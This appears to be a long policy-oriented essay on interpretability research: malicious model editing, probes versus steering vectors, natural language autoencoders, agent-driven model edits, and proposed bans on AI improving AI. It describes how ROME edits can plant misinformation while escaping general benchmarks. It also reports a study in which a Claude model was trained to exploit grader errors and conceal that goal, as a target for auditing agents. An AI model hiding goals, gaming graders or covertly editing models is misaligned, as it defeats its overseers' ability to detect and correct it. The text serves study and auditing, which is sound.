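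*EditRisk-Bench* supports part of this case. A few malicious edits hardly changed Llama 3 8B's scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning. ROME edits that inserted misinformation, for instance, lowered one score from 62.2 to 61.1 percent. Mao and colleagues conclude that such edits are difficult to detect. Their figures for unrelated answers suggest more collateral damage than these scores show, but a buyer who ran only the general tests would miss it.

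The claim that editing is highly effective needs more caution. Youssef and colleagues cite a 99.8 percent success rate for ROME, which comes from the kind of test that Yang and colleagues found too lenient. *EditRisk-Bench* gives WISE a success rate of 100 percent on Llama 3 8B Instruct, while Yang and colleagues got 12 percent from WISE on Llama 3 8B. The models and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the scoring method matters a great deal. The strongest results in *EditRisk-Bench* also come from methods that leave the original weights unchanged. Putting the false claim in the prompt carried it into longer chains of reasoning better than ROME did.

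The failures of editing probably hinder good uses more than bad ones. A company that wants to keep a model's knowledge current needs thousands of corrections, and sequential editing breaks down by that point. Someone who wants a model to repeat one false claim may need only a single edit, which has a fair chance of working. Small corrections, such as fixing a wrong answer or removing a person's private data, are still possible. The free-answer test used editing to correct wrong answers, and ROME fixed about two in three of them on Llama 3 8B.

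Edits leave traces in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal the edited layer, because the edit adds multiples of one list of numbers to every row of the matrix. In the worked example, the rows of W were at right angles before the edit. Afterward they are (1, 0) and (2, 1), which point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. The effect is much fainter in a large matrix. Mao and colleagues found that trained classifiers could recognize ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but not edits by methods they weren't trained on. Undoing an edit to the weights was hard without the original model.

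The best argument against treating editing as a special danger is that ordinary fine-tuning can make the same changes. Youssef and colleagues answer that fine-tuning needs hundreds of examples, while ROME needs one and alters at most 1 percent of the weights. That difference holds for teaching a model a new task but is much weaker for changing a fact. On Llama 2 7B, a fine-tuning method called FT-M corrected 61.1 percent of answers, compared with 58.5 percent for ROME. In *EditRisk-Bench*, fine-tuning a model on malicious claims lowered its general scores about as little as ROME did. Editing makes small, targeted changes somewhat easier to make and perhaps harder to spot. If a law forbade AI systems to edit models but let them fine-tune, they could still make nearly all the same changes.

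## Whether the direction that detects a concept also controls it

Two earlier results suggest that finding something inside a model and changing it are different problems. In AxBench, mean-difference vectors were among the best detectors but steered badly, and Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a fact appears barely helps in choosing where to edit it. Yet researchers often steer with the same direction they used for detection, as in the two-dimensional example, which used w for both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much this weakens steering in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

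### Why a good detector can be a poor steering direction

In the earlier example, the average hidden states of the developer's formal and casual texts differ by Δμ = (2, 1). To detect formality, the developer needs a direction w for which the score w · h is reliably higher for formal texts than for casual ones.

A better detector than Δμ would account for how much texts of the same kind vary. Suppose that the first number in the hidden state also depends on the text's subject, and has a variance of 4 among formal texts and 4 among casual ones. The second number has a variance of only 0.25 in each group, and the two numbers vary independently. The gap of 2 in the first number is then one standard deviation, while the gap of 1 in the second is two, so a good detector should rely mostly on the second number.

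The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of Δμ by the corresponding variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). In a real model the numbers vary together, so a matrix Σ, the within-class covariance, replaces the separate variances, and the discriminant is Σ⁻¹Δμ. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score separates them better.

The first number varies too widely to be a reliable sign of formality, but later layers may still depend on it. A step of length 1 along the better detector, (0.5, 4), changes almost only the second number. It moves the hidden state only 55 percent as far in the direction of Δμ as an equally long step along Δμ. If the output responds to movement along Δμ, steering with the better detector will be about half as strong as steering with Δμ.

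Sadeghi and Becker compare a whole family of directions between these two:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance in every direction before the division. When λ is small, the real variances matter and the result is a covariance-adjusted detector. When λ is very large, it swamps them, every entry gets divided by nearly the same number, and the result is Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension, which is 2.125 in the example. Detection in the table is the chance that a random formal text scores higher than a random casual one, for bell-shaped classes. (This measure is the AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5.)

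| λ | Direction | Detection | Movement along Δμ per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.12, 0.99) | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| τ | (0.61, 0.79) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Very large | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In real models, the best detector need not be at λ = 0. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions. Their estimate of Σ therefore showed no variation in many directions and could not be inverted without a nonzero λ.

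### Detection and steering along the family

Sadeghi and Becker ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using one layer a little before the middle of each model. They used true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed 14 directions for each concept from half of the data and tested them on the other half.

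The measure of steering toward truthfulness was how much more likely the true answer became relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure was the odds of words like "great" against words like "awful".

Like Paulo and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker compared interventions of equal strength, which they measured by how much each one disturbed the model on unrelated text:

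K = average over x of Σ p₀(v | x) log [p₀(v | x) / p_T(v | x)]

The average runs over 200 neutral sentences x, and the sum over every possible next token v. p₀ is the token's probability without steering and p_T its probability with steering, so K is zero if steering changes no prediction. They fixed K at about 0.002, a very small disturbance, roughly equal to shifting two equally likely tokens to 53 and 47 percent.

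The ranges in the table contain the directions that the data could not distinguish from the best one. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ, which is close to the best detector, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| | Best detection | Best steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25 | 19 |
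| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79 | 34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100 | 54 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. A direction that barely detects a concept can evidently still control it, since Gemma's mean difference steered the model despite AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63 on the two concepts, which are close to chance.

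The separation between detection and steering held in all six cases when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, but the exact position of the best steering direction depends on the setup. Sentiment had looked like a partial exception when the detector read up to 120 words of each review and the steering prompt contained only the first 24. In that setup, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. With matched texts, the direction at τ steered much worse, and the advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Gemma's 130 percent for truthfulness comes mainly from a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two thirds with the matched texts.

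Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept met the criterion they had set in advance for a separation. In four of the 59, the two ranges overlapped, which the criterion allowed. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had no steering effect.

Geometry explains much of the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect from how far it could move the hidden state along Δμ within the fixed disturbance. Their predictions correctly located the best steering range in all six cases but underestimated several effects, especially in Gemma. They calculated their detectors by formula, and a probe trained in the usual way may have a somewhat different direction. They also measured changes in how strongly a model prefers an answer, and these changes don't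 necessarily alter the answer it gives.

### Carrying a direction to another model

Two models have different hidden states, so a direction from one is meaningless in the other unless it is translated. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts, none of them about truthfulness or sentiment, through two models, A and B. They then fitted two linear maps, M_AB from A's hidden states to B's and M_BA from B's to A's.

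A steering direction is a movement of the hidden state, so the researchers translated it forward from model A to model B, as M_AB Δμ. A probe scores hidden states, so applying A's probe to B means translating B's hidden state back into A's terms and scoring it there. This is equivalent to using the direction M_BAᵀw in B. Probes that were instead translated forward into Gemma lost nearly all their ability to detect the concept.

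Across the twelve transfers, which covered three models and two concepts, the translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's performance above chance. The translated mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own mean differences. In 11 of the 12 transfers, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

That count is less decisive than it sounds. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to call a share of at least 80 percent strong and a share below 50 percent weak. By that rule, one transfer favored probes, two worked well for both uses, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering kept between 50 and 80 percent. AUROC also overstates how much probes keep when they start near its maximum. On a scale without a maximum, probes kept 65 to 79 percent and beat steering in 9 of the 12 transfers. Some of the loss in steering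 may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral ones. The 12 transfers also aren't independent tests, because they involve only three models. Sadeghi and Becker rightly describe the result as a tendency.

### Features and layers with different roles

Sadeghi and Becker built their directions from labeled texts. An SAE supplies thousands of ready-made directions, and the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, one of the replies to AxBench, rates each feature on both detection and control, starting from the 20 tokens that the feature should promote according to vocabulary projection.

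The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also among those 20. For the output score, the researchers strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size V, they compute (1 − r/V) × p and subtract the same quantity for the unaltered model. A feature gets a high output score if strengthening it makes one of the 20 a likely next token.

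Researchers scored 6,800 features in two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and features in between had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both.

One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was practically zero. Strengthening it moderately did nothing useful, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Someone choosing features by the texts that activate them would have picked the first and passed over the second. Discarding features with output scores below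 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them and clearly improved steering.

Both scores depend on vocabulary projection, which is less reliable in early and middle layers. A feature whose effect doesn't show up as particular words could have a low output score and still matter, so the two roles may overlap more than the scores suggest. Like the other tests of causal labels, the output score requires an intervention, but only one altered run per feature.

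The best layer for detecting a concept may also differ from the best layer for steering it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions such as joy and anger in three models that process text, audio and images. At every layer, they trained a probe to detect emotions. They also added an emotion direction at each layer and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the text the model wrote.

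| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for detection | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues report that steering Qwen toward joy was about 26 times stronger in the middle-to-late layers than at the best layer for detection. However, they added the direction at four layers in the first case and at only one in the second. Adding it at layer 18 alone raised the probability of joy by 0.152, while adding it at layer 27, the best layer for detection, raised it by 0.021, a ratio of about seven. Even this smaller ratio is uncertain, because the margin of error for each effect included zero.

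They attribute the gap to timing. On average, the word for the target emotion first appeared among Qwen's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23, so a change at layer 27 may come too late to affect the choice. Layer 27 is also Qwen's last, so no later layer can use the change.

Three models are too few to show that the best steering layers form a narrow band in every architecture. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect when they steered MiniCPM at four layers, so its best steering layer may not be meaningful. Layers that were better for detection also tended to be somewhat better for steering, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.55.

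Sadeghi and Becker's tests at ten depths give better support for the general point that good detection does not guarantee effective steering. In Llama, detection of truthfulness fell only from 0.946 at layer 10 to 0.937 at layer 28, while the mean difference's steering effect fell from 0.455 to 0.011. A developer who looked only at detection would see little reason to prefer layer 10. For sentiment, though, steering was still strong at layer 28, so late layers do not always steer poorly.

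### Detectable errors that steering did not correct

Controlling a model's tone is easier than making it answer correctly. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B made on multiple-choice medical questions. Some of these mistakes, which Liu calls overthinking errors, looked avoidable because the model had answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

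A probe could tell overthinking errors from other errors, but not well. It was right 71.6 percent of the time, and always naming the more common kind would have been right 66.7 percent of the time. It recognized only 34 percent of the overthinking errors. (The abstract gives 71.6 percent as balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of error equally, but the body of the paper gives 62.3 percent for that.)

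Liu then steered the model in 29 ways, varying the direction, the strength and the number of layers, on up to 1,273 test questions. No version reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a direction specific to the kind of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and steering with a direction common to all kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 points. In the three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the model's answers, but more of the changes were harmful than helpful. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

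A stronger probe didn't help, which suggests that the weakness of the probe wasn't the problem. A probe that separated correct answers from overthinking errors reached 81.5 percent, but steering based on that contrast gained a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. Liu's explanation is that the error direction overlaps with directions the model needs for answering. Removing the error direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average.

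A simpler explanation is that a probe can detect a wrong answer without identifying the right one. One fixed vector would have to supply a different correction for each question. Liu did get a gain of 2.8 points by training a small network whose adjustment depended on the hidden state. The network corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Ten prompts also failed to improve accuracy reliably, so the difficulty wasn't limited to steering.

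The probes were still useful when Liu only needed to read the model. With one trained to predict whether an answer was correct, Liu could withhold the 40 percent of answers that looked least reliable. Accuracy on the rest was 72.3 percent, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they steered their three models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Steering turned an additional 18 to 44 percent of wrong answers into abstentions when the model had rarely repeated the answer in five further attempts, but only 2 to 5 percent when it had repeated the answer at least four times. Steering seldom recovered a correct answer that had appeared in another attempt, and a random direction did so about as often. In this experiment, the detector steered Qwen and Gemma nearly as well as the mean difference did, so the gap between detection and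 control is small for some concepts.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions of this kind track the probability the model already assigns to each answer, and doubt that they represent correctness. Correct answers are often more probable, so a direction for probability can look like a direction for correctness. To test this, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On two sets of questions, these probes still identified correct answers better than a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability.

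In one experiment, a fixed steering vector built to make Gemma 3 4B favor correct answers did so when the model already preferred the correct answer. When the model preferred the wrong answer, the same vector pushed it further toward that answer. If this pattern holds generally, the vector would do harm on exactly the questions that need correcting, and good performance in both detection and steering wouldn't prove that a direction has the right label.

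### From a detector to a steering vector

These experiments support treating detection and steering as separate activities. If an AI system builds an accurate probe for deception, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that steering along its direction would make a model less deceptive. Probes can also be useful without steering, as Liu's was for withholding doubtful answers, and an exemption that covered only detection would keep that benefit.

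The gap is much less reassuring as a barrier to steering. Anyone who calculates the detector as w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ has already calculated the mean difference, Δμ, which steered every model in Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment. Someone who trains a probe by another method can skip Δμ, but still has the labeled hidden states and can calculate it by averaging each group and subtracting.

The labeled hidden states can come from a different model than the one being steered. Sadeghi and Becker took a mean difference from Llama, translated it with a map fitted on neutral text, and used it to steer Gemma. The translated vector had 44 percent of the effect of Gemma's own vector for truthfulness and 72 percent for sentiment. They produced it without intervening on either model.

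Having a vector does not guarantee that steering will work, as the medical study shows. But testing it can take only a few trial runs. Sadeghi and Becker had fixed their main layer in advance and tried only six strengths. For a concept like sentiment, an AI system limited to reading could therefore do most of the preparation for steering. It would still need permission to add the vector to the hidden state and a few runs to set the strength.

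## How a description can lead to a change in a model

The steering vectors in the previous section came from hidden states that researchers had sorted into two groups. A method published in May 2026 converts edited text into a steering vector almost directly, so a label can also lead to a change in a model, even though it is only text.

### Turning edited text into a steering vector

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models, which they call natural language autoencoders (NLAs), to translate between hidden states and text. In each pair, the verbalizer receives a single hidden state from the model under study and writes an explanation of it, up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces a list of numbers that should be as close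 as possible to the original hidden state. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged throughout.

With h for the hidden state, V(h) for the explanation and R(V(h)) for the reconstruction, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the same idea as an SAE, but with a few paragraphs of text in the middle instead of a list of feature activations. If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it and the reconstruction error goes up. The researchers can therefore train the verbalizer without knowing the correct explanation of any hidden state.

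They report the result as the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose there are two hidden states, (3, 1) and (1, 3), so that the average is (2, 2) and each lies at a squared distance of 2 from it. If the reconstructor produces (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), each squared error is 0.5 and the share explained is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

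The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Both halves first learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each token, and this stage alone gave 0.3 to 0.4. When the researchers skipped it in early experiments, some verbalizers came to write garbled text even as the score rose, since nothing in L requires the text to be readable. To check that the finished verbalizers weren't using a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

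An explanation can be false even when it produces a good reconstruction. One explanation of a couplet about a rabbit included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had nothing similar for claims about what the model was planning, so they tested one of those by steering.

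They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

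Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

Then they rescaled the difference and added it to the hidden state at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

This is ordinary steering, except that the strength scales with the length of the hidden state. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and Δ points in the direction (0, 1), an α of 0.5 adds (0, 2.5) to h. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error they share.

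With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers say that steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd. Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit seems to have replaced the planned word without leading the model to plan a working rhyme. An α of 0.5 is also a heavy intervention, because it adds a vector half as long as the hidden state.

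A more direct version failed on Opus 4.6. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, the model behaved as before. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector might have promoted that word without touching any plan. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. The prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of one token in the prompt and steered with the average difference. The model then gave odd numbers far more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The edit reversed a claim about the situation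 and didn't name the answer. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface for developers.

The steering results are modest, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were not trying to outperform other methods. The results matter for an exemption because the researchers did so little work between the description and the intervention. They changed a few words, and the reconstructor supplied the vector. They call the verbalizer a "reader" and the reconstructor a "writer", and suggest that future researchers could train the writer to produce steering vectors and probes from any description.

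A developer can't train the verbalizer without the reconstructor, because the reconstruction error shows whether an explanation is any good. After training, the verbalizer works alone, so an AI system could use it without the reconstructor. Both are already in circulation. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several open models, along with its training code, according to its announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

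### Using labels to choose what to change

Most labels don't come with a reconstructor, but someone can still use them to find where to intervene. Clamping all 131,000 features of an SAE to test them would take a long time, while searching their labels for the word "age" takes seconds. An AI agent could then clamp only the few dozen features it had found. It would still need to test these because many would detect the concept without controlling it.

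In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system that explains a model's decisions and then corrects the model, without requiring the user to know anything about neural networks. In his example, a general practitioner consults a medical model about surgery and asks which factors affected its recommendation. An investigator, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, answers that the recommendation depended mainly on the patient's heart condition and age, and partly on hair color. The doctor replies that hair color should not matter.

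An agent then looks for the components that carry information about hair color, using neuron descriptions among other tools. It compares several ways of changing those components, including steering, erasing a concept and editing weights. It picks the one that should do the least damage elsewhere, makes the change and reports back. The change is permanent and is meant to improve the model for every later patient.

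The investigator was built to describe the medical model, but the agent can also use it to help retrain that model. The agent writes a question, "Is hair color influencing the decision?", and the desired answer, "No". It then uses backpropagation, the standard calculation in training, to work out how the medical model's weights should change so that the investigator will answer "No". Barez calls comparable tools from other groups "read-only" and says his own system is built around intervention from the start.

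The check at the end of this example is weak. The agent changes the weights to make the investigator answer "No", then confirms the correction by asking the investigator the same question. The medical model might still rely on hair color in some form that the investigator no longer recognizes. A better check would be to change the hair color in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the general reason in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares interpretability to a hidden test and warns developers against training production models on its outputs, because the test would then no longer be independent.

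Barez also argues that if an intervention fixes the problem, the system must have found the right component. Results from Hase and colleagues count against this, since editing a fact worked about as well at layers where tracing had not located the fact.

He is more careful about wrong labels. A neuron that is active on "patient age 72" might represent age, or it might represent medical risk in general. If the agent suppressed it to correct a bias about age, it could also remove legitimate caution about risky operations. To find out which the neuron represents, the agent would compare its activity on young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. This test reads the model without changing it. More accurate labels make edits safer, which is a good reason to want them and a reason not to treat labeling and editing as unrelated.

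The agenda is still a proposal, and the Foresight Institute's profile *Fazl Barez* lists building it as a 2026 project. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) is a precedent. It presents a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit generalized additive models. In these simpler models, each input contributes separately to the prediction. A graph of that contribution both explains the model and determines its predictions, so a doctor who redraws the graph edits the model. A language model's weights are separate from the text explaining them, so Barez needs an agent to get from one to the other.

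In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field should judge its findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research. Some decisions don't change the model. For example, a company might cancel a release after reading an explanation. But the companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), also lists "improvements" among the things that good interpretability should enable.

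A loosely worded exemption might well cover Barez's system, because the agenda has "automated interpretability" in its title and a human expert gives every instruction. But the expert, a doctor, contributes only one sentence about hair color, and an AI system decides which weights to change and changes them.

### Learning how to build better models

A description can also help people build a better model without steering or editing the one it describes. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, argue that this makes interpretability risky. In their view, sufficiently powerful AI threatens society, and the threat grows with its power. The better people understand a model, the more easily they can improve it, so interpretability research can increase the danger it is supposed to reduce.

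Their main example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, is a poor one. The paper found a new pattern in how model size should grow with available computing power, which led to a model that outperformed its competitors. This was an insight into language models, but it concerned how large a model to train, not what happens inside one.

They also quote Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who reported that two papers on more capable models cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. This case has become the standard example. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the tokens before it. An induction head is an attention unit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Grete Stern" and later "Grete", an induction head makes "Stern" more likely.

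*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), one of the two papers, introduced H3, an alternative to attention. The researchers wanted to improve state space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. These models need less computation than Transformers on long texts, but they had performed worse on language. To find out why, the researchers trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model must output the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it is given several pairs of tokens and must output the partner of one of them. The researchers then designed H3 to do both tasks and tested it on real text. The table gives accuracy on the tasks in percent, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

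| | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction task | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Perplexity on web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Perplexity with two attention layers added | not given | 19.8 | 19.6 | does not apply |

Interpretability deserves part of the credit. Fu and colleagues say they drew on tasks that researchers studying induction heads had proposed as the basis of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. From those tasks they learned what older state space models couldn't do, and fixing those weaknesses brought perplexity to within 0.4 of a Transformer's. The layer's design, though, came from earlier state space models and from linear attention, an existing variant of attention that needs less computation.

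Fu and colleagues' most striking result came from an H3 model that kept two attention layers and beat the Transformer by 1.0. H3 itself contributed little to this result. Gated State Spaces had failed the induction task almost completely, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 of the H3 version.

H3 did have some lasting influence. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, calls it the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention in language. The survey also traces later work on running such models efficiently to the H3 paper's fast computing method, FlashConv, which had no connection with induction heads. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the H3 paper, judged that the paper would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but the post's author became more worried about publishing interpretability research.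 *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* uses H3 to defend the field against the charge that it never improves anything.

The H3 case is real but limited evidence to consider in writing an exemption. It shows that an account of a mechanism can point to what another architecture lacks. A label such as "the word stop" conveys much less, and Fu and colleagues probably could not have learned from a million such labels why state space models were struggling. It was also people who found induction heads and designed the new layer.

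In a more recent case, an AI system wrote the explanations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a verbalizer on five such conversations. The explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Repairing such data will improve the next model, and finding the fault doesn't require adding a vector or editing a weight.

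### Descriptions for people and descriptions for AI systems

Shovelain and Mckernon think making AI understandable to humans is much safer than making it understandable to AI. They fear that a model able to explain its own neurons and write code could improve itself rapidly, and they see GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 as a step in that direction. One commenter agreed and said that using AI to interpret AI is a clear path to automating AI research, though perhaps an inevitable one.

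If they are right, automated interpretability is by definition the riskier kind, because an AI system writes the description and has it before any person does. It is also hard to separate the human and AI audiences, because an explanation in English is as useful to an agent as to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite agents' ability to search and summarize the output as an advantage of NLAs.

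The argument is weakest in the step from explanation to improvement. Shovelain and Mckernon don't say how a model would use labels for its neurons to write a better successor, and GPT-4's labels were poor descriptions even of what the neurons did. The concern is more convincing for diagnoses. An agent with access to NLA explanations and the training data could in principle have traced the language problem to the faulty examples. If it had also been allowed to correct them, it would have improved an AI system by an ordinary method.

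Shovelain and Mckernon think studying a model's values is much safer than studying its plans, because a developer could use knowledge of the plans to improve the model's planning. They also expect little danger from very narrow findings about a single model. Their advice to researchers includes moving to safer topics and sharing sensitive results only with selected people, an option they take from Hobbhahn and Chan. They compare this, imperfectly, to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories. If an AI system produces the results, an AI laboratory would also have to control which other AI systems can read them.

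Amodei argues for much more interpretability research, and quickly. He says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions, and notes that the law already requires explanations for mortgage assessments. He reasons that AI will keep advancing anyway, so the greater danger is deploying very powerful systems that nobody understands. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing models within five to ten years, and thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

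Shovelain and Mckernon concede part of this, writing that if very powerful AI is coming regardless, interpretability becomes more valuable and its side effects matter less. They also acknowledge that companies might do the research less cautiously if safety-minded researchers abandoned it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can slow AI down. A law that did slow it would weaken Amodei's argument for haste, but people would still need to understand the models that already exist.

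There is now some evidence of the protective benefit he had in mind. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the automated graders used in training, and to conceal that goal. The goal produced odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and AI agents had to find the cause. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents that could read an NLA's explanations succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, while agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, and the NLA gave no further help when agents could search the early training data, which described the grader errors. But a real auditor may not have access to that data.

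### What "only descriptive" can mean

Labeling is "only descriptive" because it leaves the model under study unchanged, but people and AI systems can use a label for more than description. In one case, changing a few words in an explanation of a couplet and doing one subtraction produced a steering vector. In another, explanations of stray Russian replies led to the discovery of a fault in the training data.

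Lawmakers could not reasonably require that a description never contribute to a change in a model, because no useful description would meet that requirement. A score on an arithmetic test describes a model, and a developer who sees a low score may add more arithmetic to the training data. A rule that barred AI systems from producing any information that could contribute to a change would also bar them from testing models for safety.

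Descriptions differ in how much more work is needed to change the model and in who does it. Fu and colleagues had to invent a layer and train new models with it. In Barez's example, a doctor only has to object to hair color, and the agent does the remaining work. A model still changes only when someone adds a vector, alters weights or trains again, and permission to write labels doesn't include permission to do any of these.

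Developers can also read a description, adjust the training and read again. Amodei advises against doing this too often in one production run, because each round passes a little information from the test to the training process. An AI system that only wrote labels could take part in every round, while another system or a person made the adjustments.

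## What proposed bans on AI improving AI say about this work

People who want to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) have drafted several bans that would cover AI work on AI. These drafts are mainly meant to stop the creation of more capable models. Whether they would let an AI system label, steer or edit another model is usually open to interpretation.

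### What the drafts forbid

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years, comes closest to a direct ban on AI improving AI. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The blogger starship006 (2024) quotes the plan as barring AI systems from "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". An AI could still write "trivial functions" or correct typos in code, but a language model could not train itself by optimizing its own weights. The aim is to keep any feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise and understand.

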